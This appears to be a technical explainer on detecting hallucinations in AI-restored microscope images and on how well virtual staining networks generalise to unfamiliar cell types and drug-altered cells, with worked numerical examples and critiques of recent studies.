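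Recalibration can restore the guarantee for a new microscope. Ye and colleagues applied a network trained on the public collection, without retraining it, to multiphoton images of mouse whisker pad. They recalibrated the intervals on 32 sites and tested them on 32 others. They had to average 20 scans of each site to get a reference image. All 64 sites came from the same kind of fixed tissue, so the new guarantee wouldn't extend to other tissue, such as a tumour.

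### Rescanning the uncertain regions

Ye and colleagues also used the intervals to choose which pixels a microscope should rescan. After one quick scan, the network restores the image and marks the pixels with the widest intervals. The microscope rescans only those pixels, the network processes all the scans together, and the cycle repeats up to 19 times.

The team simulated the rescans in software by substituting pixels from scans it had already recorded. The reduction in light exposure depended on how densely structure filled the image. In a sparse confocal sample, the method rescanned 6% of the pixels and reduced light exposure by a reported factor of 16.7. In a dense multiphoton sample, it had to rescan 80%, and the factor was only 1.25. For three channels of a two-photon sample, the factors were between 2.6 and 5.6.

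The figure of 16.7 is 1 divided by 0.06, so it appears to leave out the first full scan. One full scan followed by 19 rescans of 6% uses as much light as 2.14 full scans. Twenty full scans would use about 9 times as much light, so the saving is still large.

The guarantee formally holds only for the first scan, because later inputs depend on the network's uncertainty and no longer resemble the calibration data. Ye and colleagues found that this mattered little in practice. The microscope also never rescans regions where the network is wrong but its interval is narrow, which is a more serious problem for detecting hallucinations.

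### Degrading the restored image again

A re-degradation test avoids asking the network how sure it is. HallAssess, from the 2025 preprint *No-Reference Hallucination Assessment for AI-Reconstructed Fluorescence Microscopy Image*, works in three steps:

1. Restore the low-quality recording with the network under test.
2. Pass the restored image through a simulated imaging model that degrades it as the microscope would.
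3. Compare the result with the original recording and treat the differences as evidence of hallucination.

The recording thus takes the place of the missing clean image. The preprint reports that HallAssess detected hallucinations in images from confocal microscopy and structured illumination microscopy (SIM), which projects patterned light onto the sample to recover finer detail. The tests covered denoising and super-resolution with several networks. A public website ranks restoration methods by their scores.

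CARE's developers had already used SQUIRREL, a program that blurs a super-resolved image and compares it with an ordinary widefield image. By that measure, CARE generally had smaller errors than an established super-resolution method on images of microtubules.

Whether re-degradation exposes an invented spot depends on the spot's brightness and the background. Suppose the microscope's blur leaves half of each pixel's light in place and sends a quarter to the neighbour on either side. If a network invents a spot of 100 photons in an empty area, re-degradation turns it into (25, 50, 25). The recording has almost no light there, so the mismatch is obvious. On a background of 400 photons per pixel, where the typical noise is 20, the same peak of 50 is only 2.5 times the noise. An invented spot of 40 photons would add 20 at its peak, equal to the typical noise, and the test could easily miss it.

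Comparing whole regions makes faint errors easier to find. If a network adds 20 photons to each pixel in a 5 × 5 patch, the total excess is 500 photons, while the noise in that total is only $\sqrt{25 \times 400} = 100$.

No amount of averaging can expose false detail that fits the recording exactly, for the reason given in the previous section. With the same blur, an evenly stained filament (100, 100, 100, 100, …) and a string of beads (200, 0, 200, 0, …) both give a recording of 100 everywhere, so a network that turns filaments into beads passes the test. This matters most for super-resolution. Li, Zhu and colleagues describe its output as a prediction at best, because the network cannot retrieve fine detail that the input lacks.

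The test can also reject a correct image if the imaging model is wrong. Thick or uneven tissue bends the light and widens the blur. Suppose the real blur acts like the simple blur applied twice, so a single spot of 400 photons is recorded as (25, 100, 150, 100, 25). A laboratory that assumes the simple blur will re-degrade the correct restoration to (0, 100, 200, 100, 0) and find a mismatch. A false restoration that spreads the spot over three pixels, (100, 200, 100), will match the recording exactly when re-degraded.

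Some networks pass the re-degradation check almost automatically. Li, Zhu and colleagues describe deconvolution networks whose training loss includes the microscope's imaging model. If that loss penalises mismatches with the recording, the network has already learned to avoid the errors that re-degradation can find, so a good score is weak evidence that the image is free of other errors.

### Planting hallucinations to test a detector

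To measure how many hallucinations a test misses, researchers need images in which they know where the false structures are. Labelling by eye is a poor substitute. When two experts marked hallucinated patches in 50 images for *HalluGen* (Kim, Tregidgo and colleagues, 2025), their agreement had a Cohen's kappa of only 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The team therefore introduced the errors deliberately, in brain MRI scans rather than microscope images. They simulated the output of a weak scanner by changing the contrast of good scans, reducing the resolution fourfold and adding blur. A diffusion model then restored the scans, starting from noise and removing it over many steps. At each step, a correction made the image agree more closely with the measurement.

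HalluGen alters this process inside one to three small patches. To create a hallucination that contradicts the measurement, it reverses the correction there. To create one that fits the measurement, it keeps the correction but pushes the patch away from the true image. Outside the patches, the image stays close to an ordinary restoration. The team made 4,350 images from 1,450 brain slices and planted no errors in a third of the images.

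Kim and colleagues then trained a network to detect hallucinations using only the restored image and the measurement. The table shows the average squared mismatch inside the patches and how well the detector performed.

| Restored image | Mismatch with measurement | Mismatch with true image | Detector's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planted hallucination | 0.006 | 0.022 | – |
| Hallucination contradicts measurement | 0.039 | 0.058 | 0.91 |
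| Hallucination consistent with measurement | 0.003 | 0.041 | 0.77 |
| Real output of other restoration networks | – | – | 0.73 |

The consistent hallucinations fit the measurement better than the ordinary restorations, although they were almost twice as far from the truth. A re-degradation test that ranked patches by mismatch would therefore rate the hallucinations as safer.

The trained detector still did better than chance on them, so it must have used something other than a mismatch. It may have learned which brain structures are unlikely given the measurement, which would be useful on real errors. It may also have learned to detect traces of HalluGen's editing, even though two experts couldn't tell the edited images from ordinary restorations (they were right 50.5% of the time). The score of 0.73 on real outputs suggests that at least part of what it learned applies to them. That test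 used 300 hand-labeled images from three other networks, and uncertain labels may have lowered the score.

All the training scans came from healthy adults. A detector for fluorescence images would need errors planted in such images, and, like the restoration network, it might be unreliable on rare cell states.

Kim and colleagues also tested common image-quality scores, which compare the restored image with the true one. SSIM (structural similarity), one of the scores CARE's developers used, had an AUROC of 0.52 for contradictory hallucinations and 0.40 for consistent ones. A value below 0.5 means that hallucinated images tended to get better scores. So a high average SSIM in a restoration paper is weak evidence that the network invents nothing, even though SSIM is calculated using the true images.

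Averaging over the whole image is one reason. Suppose an image has 100 patches, 99 with an error of 0.02 and one with 0.12. The average is 0.021, almost the same as without the bad patch. The team's own score, SHAFE, compares patches using the internal features of a pretrained network and gives the largest differences much more weight:

$$\text{SHAFE}=\sum_i w_i\,\delta_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{e^{\delta_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\delta_j/\tau}},$$

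where $\delta_i$ is the difference in patch $i$. With $\tau = 0.01$, the same image scores 0.12. Depending on the pretrained network, SHAFE reached an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.82 on contradictory hallucinations and 0.72 to 0.75 on consistent ones.

### CHEM: errors larger than the network's usual ones

The Conformal Hallucination Estimation Metric (CHEM) applies conformal intervals to textures instead of pixels. *CHEM* (Li, Rosellon-Inclan and colleagues, 2025) defines a hallucination as an image feature whose size is incompatible with noise. The method splits each image into wavelets or shearlets, small patterns each with a particular position, scale and orientation. A coefficient measures how strongly each pattern is present.

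For coefficient $j$, calibration images with known truth provide a radius $R_j$ such that the restored value lies within $R_j$ of the true value at least 99% of the time. On a separate test set, CHEM measures how far the error exceeds this radius:

$$H_j=\min\big\{\max(|\hat c_j-c_j|-R_j,\,0),\;\theta\big\}.$$

Here $\hat c_j$ is the restored coefficient, $c_j$ is the true one, and the cap $\theta$ stops a single coefficient from dominating the average. If the restored value is 0.8 and the radius is 0.3, a true value of 0.6 scores 0 and a true value of 0 scores 0.5.

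Wavelets help because they can concentrate a structured error in a few coefficients. A false texture that changes 16 pixels by 0.1 each may be too faint to stand out in any single pixel. If one wavelet matches the texture, its coefficient changes by $0.1 \times \sqrt{16} = 0.4$, which exceeds the radius of 0.3. Random noise isn't concentrated this way because it spreads over many coefficients.

Because the formula includes $c_j$, CHEM cannot check a new image that has no ground truth, but it can compare networks before they are used. Li, Rosellon-Inclan and colleagues tested it on photographs and on blurred images of galaxies, a task with the same basic forward model as fluorescence deconvolution. On the galaxies, a small wavelet-like network called Learnlets had about the same mean squared error as a U-Net but a much better CHEM score. As the U-Net trained longer, its training error kept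 falling while its CHEM score began to rise, so choosing the version with the lowest training error would have meant accepting more hallucination.

Calibration can make a network with frequent hallucinations look better than it should. If a network invents the same texture in 5% of the calibration images, the radius grows until it covers most of these errors, and CHEM gives them a score near 0. The intervals are constructed so that, for *any* network, the true coefficient falls outside them about 1% of the time on test images from the same source. CHEM therefore mostly measures how bad the exceptional errors are.

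Hallucination maps from different methods also highlight different places. On one galaxy image, the worst-scoring 1% of pixels in CHEM's map and in the null-space map of Bhadra and colleagues overlapped by only 3 to 5% of their combined area, depending on the wavelet. This is 6 to 11 times the overlap expected by chance, but most of the flagged pixels still differed. CHEM's map was far more concentrated than the others, which makes it easier to read but doesn't show that it marks the right places.

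### Which check finds which error

The table applies the checks that work on a new image to four kinds of error.

| Error in the restored image | Ensemble disagreement | Calibrated interval | Re-degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A line drawn from random noise | high if the copies draw different lines | often wide | finds it only if the line is bright compared with the noise |
| A bright spot in an empty area | low if every copy adds it | may be narrow | finds it |
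| Beads in place of an even filament, with the same recording | high if the copies choose differently | wide if both were common in training | misses it |
| A familiar structure in place of a new drug's effect, with the same recording | can be zero | can be narrow | misses it |

Of these checks, only re-degradation can expose a mistake shared by every copy of a network, provided the mistake would change the recording. Intervals and disagreement between copies can sometimes warn of ambiguity that re-degradation cannot detect, but only if the training images contained the alternative structures.

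More scans from the same microscope help only with errors that come from noise. Even after twenty scans, the filament and the beads would both average 100 in every pixel. To tell them apart, the laboratory needs a higher-resolution measurement, such as a STED image of a few of the same fields.

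## Virtual staining of unfamiliar cell types and drug-altered cells

A virtual staining network predicts the pattern a dye would produce, using only a *label-free* image, which is taken without any stain. Its input therefore lacks the light from stained structures that a restoration network receives.

Virtual staining avoids several practical problems with physical staining. Most staining procedures require fixing the cells, which kills them, so a laboratory that wants to follow a drug's effects over three days needs a separate plate for each day, and each plate has its own batch effect. Dyes can also harm living cells, and only a few can be used in one experiment before their colours overlap. According to Serrano and colleagues, the main motive for virtual staining so far has been to turn label-free images into a format that existing software for fluorescence images can analyse.

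### Predicting a dye from transmitted light

A brightfield microscope shines light through the cells. Unstained cells absorb little of it, but their dense parts bend and delay it, so these parts look slightly brighter or darker than the background when out of focus. Quantitative phase imaging measures the delay, which depends on the dry mass (everything except water) at each point. Neither kind of image singles out DNA or any particular protein the way a dye does.

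Developers train a virtual staining network on label-free and fluorescence images of the same fields of view. Training rewards the network for using any visual cue that accompanies the dye in these cells, even if a drug could change one without the other.

Suppose nuclei in healthy cells grow from 100 to 200 µm² as they copy their DNA, while the signal from a DNA dye rises from 2 units to 4. A network could predict the signal by dividing the area by 50. A drug then swells nuclei to 200 µm² without causing them to copy their DNA. The true signal stays at 2, but the network predicts 4, and the biologist concludes that the drug stops cells after they have copied their DNA. The rule could also fail for a new cell type that packs its DNA more loosely, or for a dividing cell, whose nucleus has no boundary to measure.

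In *Quantifying the uncertainty and generalisability of machine learning-based virtual staining*, Tonks (2025) calls the task ill-posed because a brightfield image does not determine a single correct stain. A re-degradation test helps little here because no simple optical formula turns a pattern of dye into a brightfield image. A laboratory could train a second network to make that conversion, but that network would learn from the same pairs. In the example, it would turn the false signal of 4 back into an area of 200 µm², which matches the input perfectly.

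### Three shifts in a drug screen

In *Can Virtual Staining for High-Throughput Screening Generalize?*, Tonks, Hood and colleagues (2024) tested virtual staining on unfamiliar cell types and drug-altered cells, using 772,416 images from a screen at the drug company GSK. The screen covered six cell lines each of lung, ovarian and breast cells, with stains for nuclei, cytoplasm and DNA damage. The team classed wells as non-toxic if they contained only solvent or any of ten candidate drugs at one of its three lowest doses. They classed wells as toxic if they contained a candidate drug at one of its three highest doses, or either of two compounds known to kill cells.

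They trained three networks, each from a different random starting point, for every combination of cell type, condition and stain, making 54 in total. Each network learned from 21,000 image pairs and was tested on images from plates not used in training. All were Pix2PixHD networks, which train against a second network that tries to tell their outputs from real stains.

The team compared virtual and real stains at three levels:

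- **Pixels.** One score was structural similarity (SSIM). The other was the peak signal-to-noise ratio, $\text{PSNR}=10\log_{10}(M^2/\text{MSE})$, where $M$ is the largest possible pixel value and MSE is the mean squared error. It is measured in decibels (dB), and higher is better.
- **Cells.** Cellpose outlined the nuclei and cells in both images. For the F1 score, a cell counted as found if the two outlines shared at least 70% of their combined area. Like the Dice score, this test can miss a large error in a nucleus's area.
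- **Biological measurements.** CellProfiler measured 209 features of each cell, such as size, brightness and texture. For the 20 most informative, the team divided the average error by the feature's standard deviation in the real stain. If nuclear area has a standard deviation of 40 µm² and the virtual stain is off by 12 µm² on average, this normalised error is 0.3.

Each reported score is the difference from the score of a baseline network trained on the same cell type and condition as the test images. The table covers the nuclear and cytoplasmic stains.

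| Training images → test images | Pixels | Cells | Biological measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-toxic → toxic, same cell type | mostly better than baseline | better | mostly better, but worse for lung cytoplasm |
| Ovarian → lung | close to baseline | close to baseline | clearly worse |
| Ovarian or lung → breast | mostly worse | mostly worse | mostly worse |
| Breast → ovarian or lung | much worse | much worse | much worse |
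| Non-toxic lung → toxic ovarian | better | better | worse |

Surprisingly, networks trained on healthy cells predicted the stains of cells exposed to toxic drugs better than networks trained on drug-exposed cells did. For ovarian cells, this held for every stain and every measure. Tonks and colleagues suggest that healthy cultures contain a wider variety of cell states, including a little natural DNA damage, whereas toxic drugs push cells into a few similar states. Another possible reason is that wells with toxic drugs probably contained fewer surviving cells, so the same number of images gave the networks fewer cells to learn from.

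The result is weaker evidence about new drugs. The toxic test wells contained high doses of the same ten candidates that were in the non-toxic training set at low doses, so the training images may have included mild versions of many of the effects. A drug with a different mechanism from all ten would be a harder test.

Transfer between cell types was less reliable and not symmetrical. On lung cells, networks trained on ovarian cells matched the baseline for pixels and outlines, but biological measurements taken from their images were clearly less accurate. Networks trained on breast cells left out many nuclei. They had fewer examples to learn from, because the breast images contained less than half as many cells as the ovarian images and about a third as many as the lung images. That could explain why they did badly on other cell types, but not why the ovarian and lung networks did badly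 on breast cells. Tonks and colleagues attribute the sparse growth to the anatomy of the breast, although density in a well also depends on how many cells the laboratory puts in and how fast they divide.

Scores were generally better when the team changed both the cell type and the condition than when it changed the cell type alone. The largest increase in normalised error over the baseline fell from 0.3 to 0.18. Part of this improvement may come from the baseline, which for toxic test images is a network trained on toxic cells. The top row shows that such networks are the weaker kind. For example, if a transferred network scores 28 dB on both sets of test images, while the baseline scores 29 dB on non-toxic cells and 27 dB on toxic ones, the transferred network moves from 1 dB below the baseline to 1 dB above it even though its own score hasn't changed.

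The same problem affects the DNA-damage stain, which showed most directly whether a drug had harmed the genome. The baseline networks predicted this stain poorly, and the predicted spots of damage differed considerably from the real ones. Networks trained on lung cells seemed to transfer well to the other cell types, with small gains in PSNR and SSIM, but a difference near zero can mean that both networks failed.

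The normalised error ignores the direction of the errors. It is 0.3 whether half the nuclei measure 12 µm² too large and half 12 µm² too small, or every nucleus measures 12 µm² too large. In the first case the average for the well is still right, but in the second the well looks as though a drug had swollen the nuclei.

### How a better average can hide the cells that matter

Take an image of 1,000 × 1,000 pixels with brightness values from 0 to 255. It contains 100 nuclei of 1,000 pixels each, with a true brightness of 100, so background fills 90% of the image. Two of the cells are dying because of a drug. Network A is off by 10 at every pixel. Network B is off by only 8, except that it leaves out the two dying cells and is therefore off by 100 at their 2,000 pixels. Its mean squared error is

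$$\frac{998{,}000\times 8^2+2{,}000\times 100^2}{1{,}000{,}000}\approx 83.9,$$

compared with 100 for network A.

| Score | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| PSNR, whole image | 28.1 dB | 28.9 dB |
| PSNR, nuclei only | 28.1 dB | 23.9 dB |
| Nuclei found | 100 of 100 | 98 of 100 |
| Dying cells found | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |

Network B has the better PSNR and finds 98% of the nuclei, but researchers who used it in a screen would conclude that the drug kills no cells.

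Training can have the same bias as the score. *Foreground-aware Virtual Staining for Accurate 3D Cell Morphological Profiling* (2025) identifies the large, biologically irrelevant backgrounds of microscope images as a problem for the pixel-by-pixel losses that most virtual staining models use. If training minimises the absolute error, the background accounts for 88% of network B's loss and the two missing cells for 2.4%, so a small improvement in the background can reduce the loss more than drawing both cells would.

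Network A does better in this example when the error is measured only over the nuclei, but that result depends on the proportion of cells that are dying. If one cell in 1,000 were dying instead of two in 100, network B's mean squared error over the nuclei would be about 74, again lower than network A's. The laboratory therefore has to score the dying cells separately, which requires enough real stained images of them. The next section discusses how to find dying cells without a label.

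A virtual stain can also have a low average error while giving no information about individual cells. *Extracting quantitative biological information from bright-field cell images using deep learning* describes a virtual cytoplasm stain that reproduced cell counts and areas very well. The error in mean brightness was also low, but the correlation with the real values was weaker. If the true brightness of every cell lies between 95 and 105, a network that always predicts 100 is never off by more than about 5%, yet it cannot tell a bright cell from a dim one. The weaker correlation was partly due to the dye, which binds to proteins scattered unevenly through the cytoplasm and produces a texture that the network could not predict.

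### Whether the virtual stain helps later analysis

A virtual stain is usually an intermediate step, so Sengupta, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Utility of Virtual Staining for Downstream Applications*, tested whether it makes the next step more accurate. They took quantitative phase and fluorescence images of SW480 cancer cells, untreated and after 20 days on the chemotherapy drug 5-FU, and trained two virtual staining networks. In the images for outlining nuclei, the two networks had average SSIMs of 0.84 and 0.87, but the predictions included a bright glare over a dividing cell and two separate cells merged into one.

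The team then trained *task networks* on label-free, virtually stained or real fluorescence images, either to outline nuclei or to tell treated nuclei from untreated ones. They varied the networks' *capacity*, meaning how complex a relationship a network can learn, by using five networks of increasing size for each job. In separate tests, they kept the largest network and varied the number of training images, from 100 to 15,000 for outlining and from 100 to 10,000 for classification.

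Virtual staining helped when the network analyzing the images was small or had few training images. On label-free images, small networks mostly outlined the high-contrast nuclei of dividing cells and did poorly on the others, which virtual staining made easier to find. With a large network and plenty of training images, virtual staining no longer improved outlining, and classification worked better on the label-free images.

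This pattern agrees with a theorem from information theory, the *data processing inequality*. If $T$ is the treatment, $x$ the label-free image and $G(x)$ the virtual stain that the network $G$ makes from it, then

$$I\big(T;\,G(x)\big)\;\le\;I(T;\,x),$$

where $I$, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The virtual stain comes entirely from the label-free image, so it cannot contain anything new about the treatment. It can only make the information easier to use, or lose some of it. In the nuclear-area example, two nuclei of equal area but different texture would get the same virtual signal, and no later network could separate them. Sengupta and colleagues suspect that lost texture explains the drop in classification.

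The virtual stains used for classification had an average SSIM of about 0.97, higher than those used for outlining, although only the classification stains made a large task network perform worse. Each classification image shows one nucleus on a uniform black background, which is easy to reproduce and probably raised the score.

The classification result could also reflect differences between imaging sessions. The team imaged the untreated cells before treatment and the treated cells 20 days later, so the two groups were imaged in different sessions. A large classifier could have used some difference between the sessions, such as lamp brightness, that was visible in the label-free images and that virtual staining removed. In that case, part of the label-free images' higher score would be due to the session and not the treatment. Repeating the test with treated and untreated cells imaged in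 the same sessions would show whether this happened.

The study also trained the virtual staining networks on both treated and untreated cells. Its results therefore show how much a virtual stain helps on familiar cells, and the stain could well do worse on unfamiliar ones.

Biologists have been slow to rely on virtual staining. Elmalam, Ben Nedava and Zaritsky observed in *In silico labeling in cell biology* that no one had used it to discover new biology in the five years since the first demonstrations. Serrano and colleagues wrote in the 2025 preprint of their review that they knew of no published study that had used it for image-based profiling, except to evaluate the staining models.

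### Cytoland: simulated microscopes and pre-training

Sengupta and colleagues trained a new task network for each kind of image, but many laboratories would rather use existing software unchanged. The research institute CZ Biohub San Francisco developed Cytoland partly for this purpose. Cytoland, described in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, is a set of models for virtually staining nuclei and cell membranes. In its 2024 preprint, *Robust virtual staining of landmark organelles*, Liu, Hirata-Miyasaki and colleagues reported that Cellpose needed substantial retraining to work on quantitative phase images but worked well on virtual stains generated from them.

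Liu and colleagues simulated technical shifts during training to make the models robust to them. They randomly changed the contrast of the training images, scaled their brightness by up to 50%, blurred them and added noise, but the network still had to predict a sharp stain. They also rotated and rescaled the images, and used filters to imitate Zernike phase contrast, which the training images did not include.

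The team trained one model on 291 image stacks of HEK293T cells, a human kidney line, taken with a 63× lens. Its predictions remained stable when they tested it on new cultures imaged on a different day with 40× and 100× lenses. The model also worked on real phase-contrast images, where the virtual stain was sharper than the real fluorescence because the phase-contrast lens absorbs and blurs some of the emitted light.

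Simulations of this kind, such as blurring, prepare a network for changes in the microscope but do not reproduce the effects of drugs on cells. They may even hide some of those effects. A network trained to ignore brightness could miss a drug that lowers the dry mass of the whole cell, which would dim its phase image.

Liu and colleagues used pre-training to adapt virtual staining to new cell types. They first hid half of each phase image in square patches and trained the network to fill in the missing parts, which requires no stained images. They then trained it to virtually stain HEK293T cells and A549 lung cancer cells, and *fine-tuned* it by continuing its training on a small number of stained images of the new cell type. For BJ-5ta fibroblasts, a pre-trained network fine-tuned on 6 fields of view performed as well as one trained from scratch on about 100. When they used only one cell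 type throughout, the pre-trained network was no more accurate than one trained from scratch.

The team also fine-tuned the network on about 500 neurons grown from stem cells. For this test, they processed the target images to suppress dead cells, so the network learned to leave them out. The model is therefore suitable for counting healthy neurons, but it would be a bad choice for measuring how many cells a drug kills.

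One test of changing cell states used zebrafish neuromasts, small sense organs whose shape changes as the fish develops. A model trained on fish aged 3, 6 and 6.5 days gave blurry predictions at 4 days, though the researchers noticed no hallucinations. The 4-day images also came from a different microscope, so age may not be the only cause of the blur. Fine-tuning on one frame in twelve from films of five neuromasts made the predictions sharper and more accurate. However, the model was tested on the remaining frames, which showed the same neuromasts only minutes before or after the training frames. The results show that a laboratory can stain part of a film and predict the rest, but they don't show that the model would do as well on a new fish.

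Liu and colleagues report several limits of virtual staining. The virtual stains are smoother than real ones, which helps segmentation but makes them unsuitable for structures near the microscope's resolution limit. The neuromast model also stained cells around the yolk, because their size and texture resemble those of neuromast cells. The virtual membrane stain only partly corrected for photobleaching, the fading of a dye under light.

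Some cells had lost their nuclear label, and the model drew their nuclei anyway. The team presents this disagreement with the real stain as a success and describes the model as having rescued the nuclei. That is reasonable because nearly every cell in these cultures has a nucleus. But if a drug removed a protein from some of the cells, a network trained on untreated cells might still draw the protein, and the false signal would look the same as a correctly restored label.

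Chao writes in *Virtual staining for real cells*, CZ Biohub's announcement of the published paper, that the models generalise across microscopes, cell types and experimental conditions. The developers are more cautious in *Robust virtual staining of landmark organelles with Cytoland*, CZ Biohub's demonstration page for the 2D model, where they write that the model works well on quantitative phase images and "sometimes generalizes" to phase contrast and a related method.

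### Giving the network the cell's context

If the same texture implies different stains in different cell states, developers can give the network the cell's state as an extra input. *Cell context-dependent in silico organelle localization in label-free microscopy images* (*Nature Methods*, 2025) introduces CELTIC, a model that does this. Adding the cell's context improved the predicted positions of organelles, the cell's internal compartments. It also made it possible to analyse dividing cells and cells at the edge of a colony, both of which the paper treats as out-of-distribution.

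Giving a network context, such as the cell's state, can reduce its errors on rare cells. Suppose a certain texture corresponds to a stain intensity of 100 in resting cells and 20 in dividing cells, and 95% of the training cells are resting. A network trained on squared error and given only the texture predicts the same average for both, 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 20 = 96, which is off by 4 for resting cells and 76 for dividing cells. A network that also receives the cell's state can predict 100 for resting cells and 20 for dividing cells.

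The extra input has to be correct, though. If someone labels a dividing cell as resting, the network in this example predicts 100, which is slightly worse than the 96 it predicts without the label. A new drug may also put cells into a state that has no label, and a network cannot learn what a label means without training examples of it.

The CELTIC study also generated images of single cells moving from one context to another, to show how organelles rearrange without differences between individual cells obscuring the change. These images are predictions based on what the model has learned about each context. A biologist can use them to identify possible changes, but would need real stained cells in both states to confirm them.

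## Telling a rare cell state from a bad image

A dying cell shrinks, and its DNA condenses into a small, bright mass. A speck of fluorescent debris is also small and bright. Neither looks like the healthy cells that make up most training sets, so a standard OOD score rises for both, although the biologist may be looking for the dying cell and should discard the debris. The score cannot separate them because it measures only how far an image lies from the training data, not in which direction. In the toy classifier of the first section, cell Q at (2, 3) and a speck of debris at (2, −3) would both have a squared Mahalanobis distance of 36.

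Bailly, Malfante and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting abnormal cell behaviors from dry mass time series*, checked by hand why their model had flagged cells as abnormal. They filmed HeLa cells, a human cancer line, in two laboratories and estimated each cell's dry mass every ten minutes. They trained a network to predict the next 10 hours of a cell's mass from the previous 20. They counted a stretch of film as abnormal if the network's squared error was more than two standard deviations above the training average, and ranked cells as more suspicious the larger their share of abnormal stretches. They then watched the films of just over 100 flagged cells in each of three tests.

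| What the film showed | Trained and tested on laboratory A | Trained and tested on laboratory B | Trained on A, tested on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaging, segmentation or tracking error | 51 | 32 | 44 |
| Abnormal cell | 38 | 40 | 45 |
| Both | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| One or the other, impossible to say which | 8 | 10 | 4 |
| Nothing wrong | 4 | 17 | 4 |

Bailly and colleagues report a precision of 96.2% for the first and third tests, but this counts every row except the last as a success. Only 39% of the alarms in the first test and 50% in the third clearly involved an unusual cell, which is what a biologist might be looking for. The abnormal cells included dead cells, fused cells and cells that had stopped growing normally, all found without labelled examples.

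Undecidable cases could arise when cells fuse. If two neighbouring cells of 300 picograms each fuse, the recorded mass jumps to 600 picograms, as it does if the segmentation program merges their outlines. The detector received only the mass, so one that uses whole images might confuse the two less often. But the people checking the alarms had the films and still couldn't decide in 22 of 311 cases.

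### Learning what untreated cells look like

The usual way to find a phenotype (a visible change in the cells) in a screen was to label examples and train a classifier to find more. This can't find a phenotype that nobody has labelled. *A deep learning and novelty detection framework for rapid phenotyping* (Sommer, Hoefler and Samwer, 2017) combined deep learning with *novelty detection*, which learns what normal cells look like and flags the exceptions. The resulting software, CellCognition Explorer, found rare nuclear shapes without examples from the user. *Unbiased Phenotype Detection Using Negative Controls* (Janosch, Kaffka and Bickle, 2019) also searched for unknown phenotypes, using only the untreated wells as the reference.

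Untreated wells are a good source of normal cells because a screen has many of them, on the same plates and with the same dyes as the treated ones. A common way to learn from them is an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses its input to a short code and then rebuilds the input from the code. The laboratory trains it on control cells only, then runs it on treated cells and measures the reconstruction error. For a cell with measurements $x_j$ and rebuilt values $\hat x_j$,

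$$r_j = x_j-\hat x_j, \qquad s(x)=\sum_j r_j^2 .$$

Suppose we measure the areas of the nucleus and the whole cell, each in standard deviations from the control mean. In control cells, the two rise and fall together. An autoencoder that compresses each cell's measurements to a single number can store the average of the two values and return it for both.

| Cell | Measurements (nucleus, cell) | Rebuilt as | Errors $r$ | Score $s$ |
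|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary large cell | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Treated cell with a shrunken nucleus | (−1, 1) | (0, 0) | (−1, 1) | 2 |
| Ordinary cell whose nucleus looks larger because of blur | (2, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 2 |
| Giant cell | (3, 3) | (3, 3) | (0, 0) | 0 |

The shrunken nucleus stands out because its combination of measurements is unusual, though neither measurement is unusual alone. The giant cell goes undetected even though both its measurements are extreme. The survey *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Medical Imaging* says the core assumption of these methods is that the network cannot rebuild abnormal regions faithfully, and this assumption fails for the giant cell.

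The blurred cell has the same total score as the treated one, but its errors have the opposite signs, so recording the errors separately distinguishes the two cells. The errors alone don't identify the cause, because a drug that enlarges nuclei would give the same errors as the blur.

In *Anomaly detection for high-content image-based phenotypic cell profiling*, Shpigler, Kolet and colleagues (2025), from Assaf Zaritsky's group, built profiles of treatments from such reconstruction anomalies. They trained on control wells and compared the results with two standard kinds of profile on four public Cell Painting datasets. The anomaly-based profiles were more reproducible and better at identifying a compound's mechanism of action. They also complemented the standard profiles, as you'd expect if each kind catches cells that the other misses, like those in the table. The team could trace anomalies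 to relationships between measurements, like the one between nucleus and cell area in the example, which gives a biologist something specific to look for in the images.

Reproducibility is decent evidence against random debris, which is unlikely to land in every replicate of the same treatment, but it is weaker evidence against faults that repeat. A fluorescent compound will brighten every well that contains it, and if a treatment always occupies the same position on the plate, any fault at that position will recur. Grouping compounds by mechanism is a stricter test for such faults, unless compounds with the same mechanism also have the same colour or sit in the same area of the plate.

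A laboratory with some labelled anomalies can train a second model to recognise the kind it is looking for. *Identification of single-cell blasts in pediatric acute myeloid leukemia using an autoencoder* did this with measurements of 23 cell markers instead of images. The autoencoder was trained on cells from children in remission, and a classifier then used the autoencoder's 23 reconstruction errors for each cell to identify malignant cells. The researchers avoided adult bone marrow as the reference because age differences could have looked like disease. A microscopy version would need labelled examples of debris and blur as well as rare cells.

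Choosing the autoencoder with the most accurate reconstructions could be a mistake, because one that copied every image perfectly, including debris, would flag nothing. *Inductive bias influences the spatial scale of biological features learned from images* found that reconstruction accuracy poorly predicted how well a model did on later biological tasks.

### Anomalies that arise by chance

Some cells in any group are further from average than the rest. Imai, Iida and colleagues (2022) had to deal with this in *Label-free morphological sub-population cytometry for sensitive phenotypic screening*, when they looked for small groups of drug-responsive cells in a cell model of an inherited neuromuscular disease. They took 14 shape measurements of each cell, ranked the treated cells by Mahalanobis distance from the controls, and kept the more distant half. After treatment with a hormone, an average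 of 76% of the measurements differed significantly from the controls, compared with 46% without this selection.

Selection alone can cause part of such an increase. Even if a drug did nothing, keeping the more distant half of the cells would raise the standard deviation of every measurement by about 14%, assuming the 14 measurements followed a joint normal distribution. Imai and colleagues reported more variable cell sizes after hormone treatment, and selection could produce this kind of result.

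They did test for chance anomalies by using control cells as both the reference and the "treated" group. The method produced anomalies, but these did not disrupt the clusters formed by the hormone-treated cells. Any laboratory with spare control wells can run the same test, and should do so before interpreting a group of anomalies as a drug response.

### A cell state missing from the labels

A detector can also flag a normal cell state because it was missing from the training set. In *A deep learning approach for time-consistent cell cycle phase prediction*, Bonte, Pourcelot and colleagues (2025) collected 982,332 images of HeLa nuclei to train a model that recognises the cell cycle phase from a DNA dye alone. Cells grow in phase G1, copy their DNA in S, and prepare to divide and then divide in G2/M. The team imaged the cells every 20 minutes for 40 hours and labelled each nucleus using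 two additional fluorescent markers whose brightness changes with the phase.

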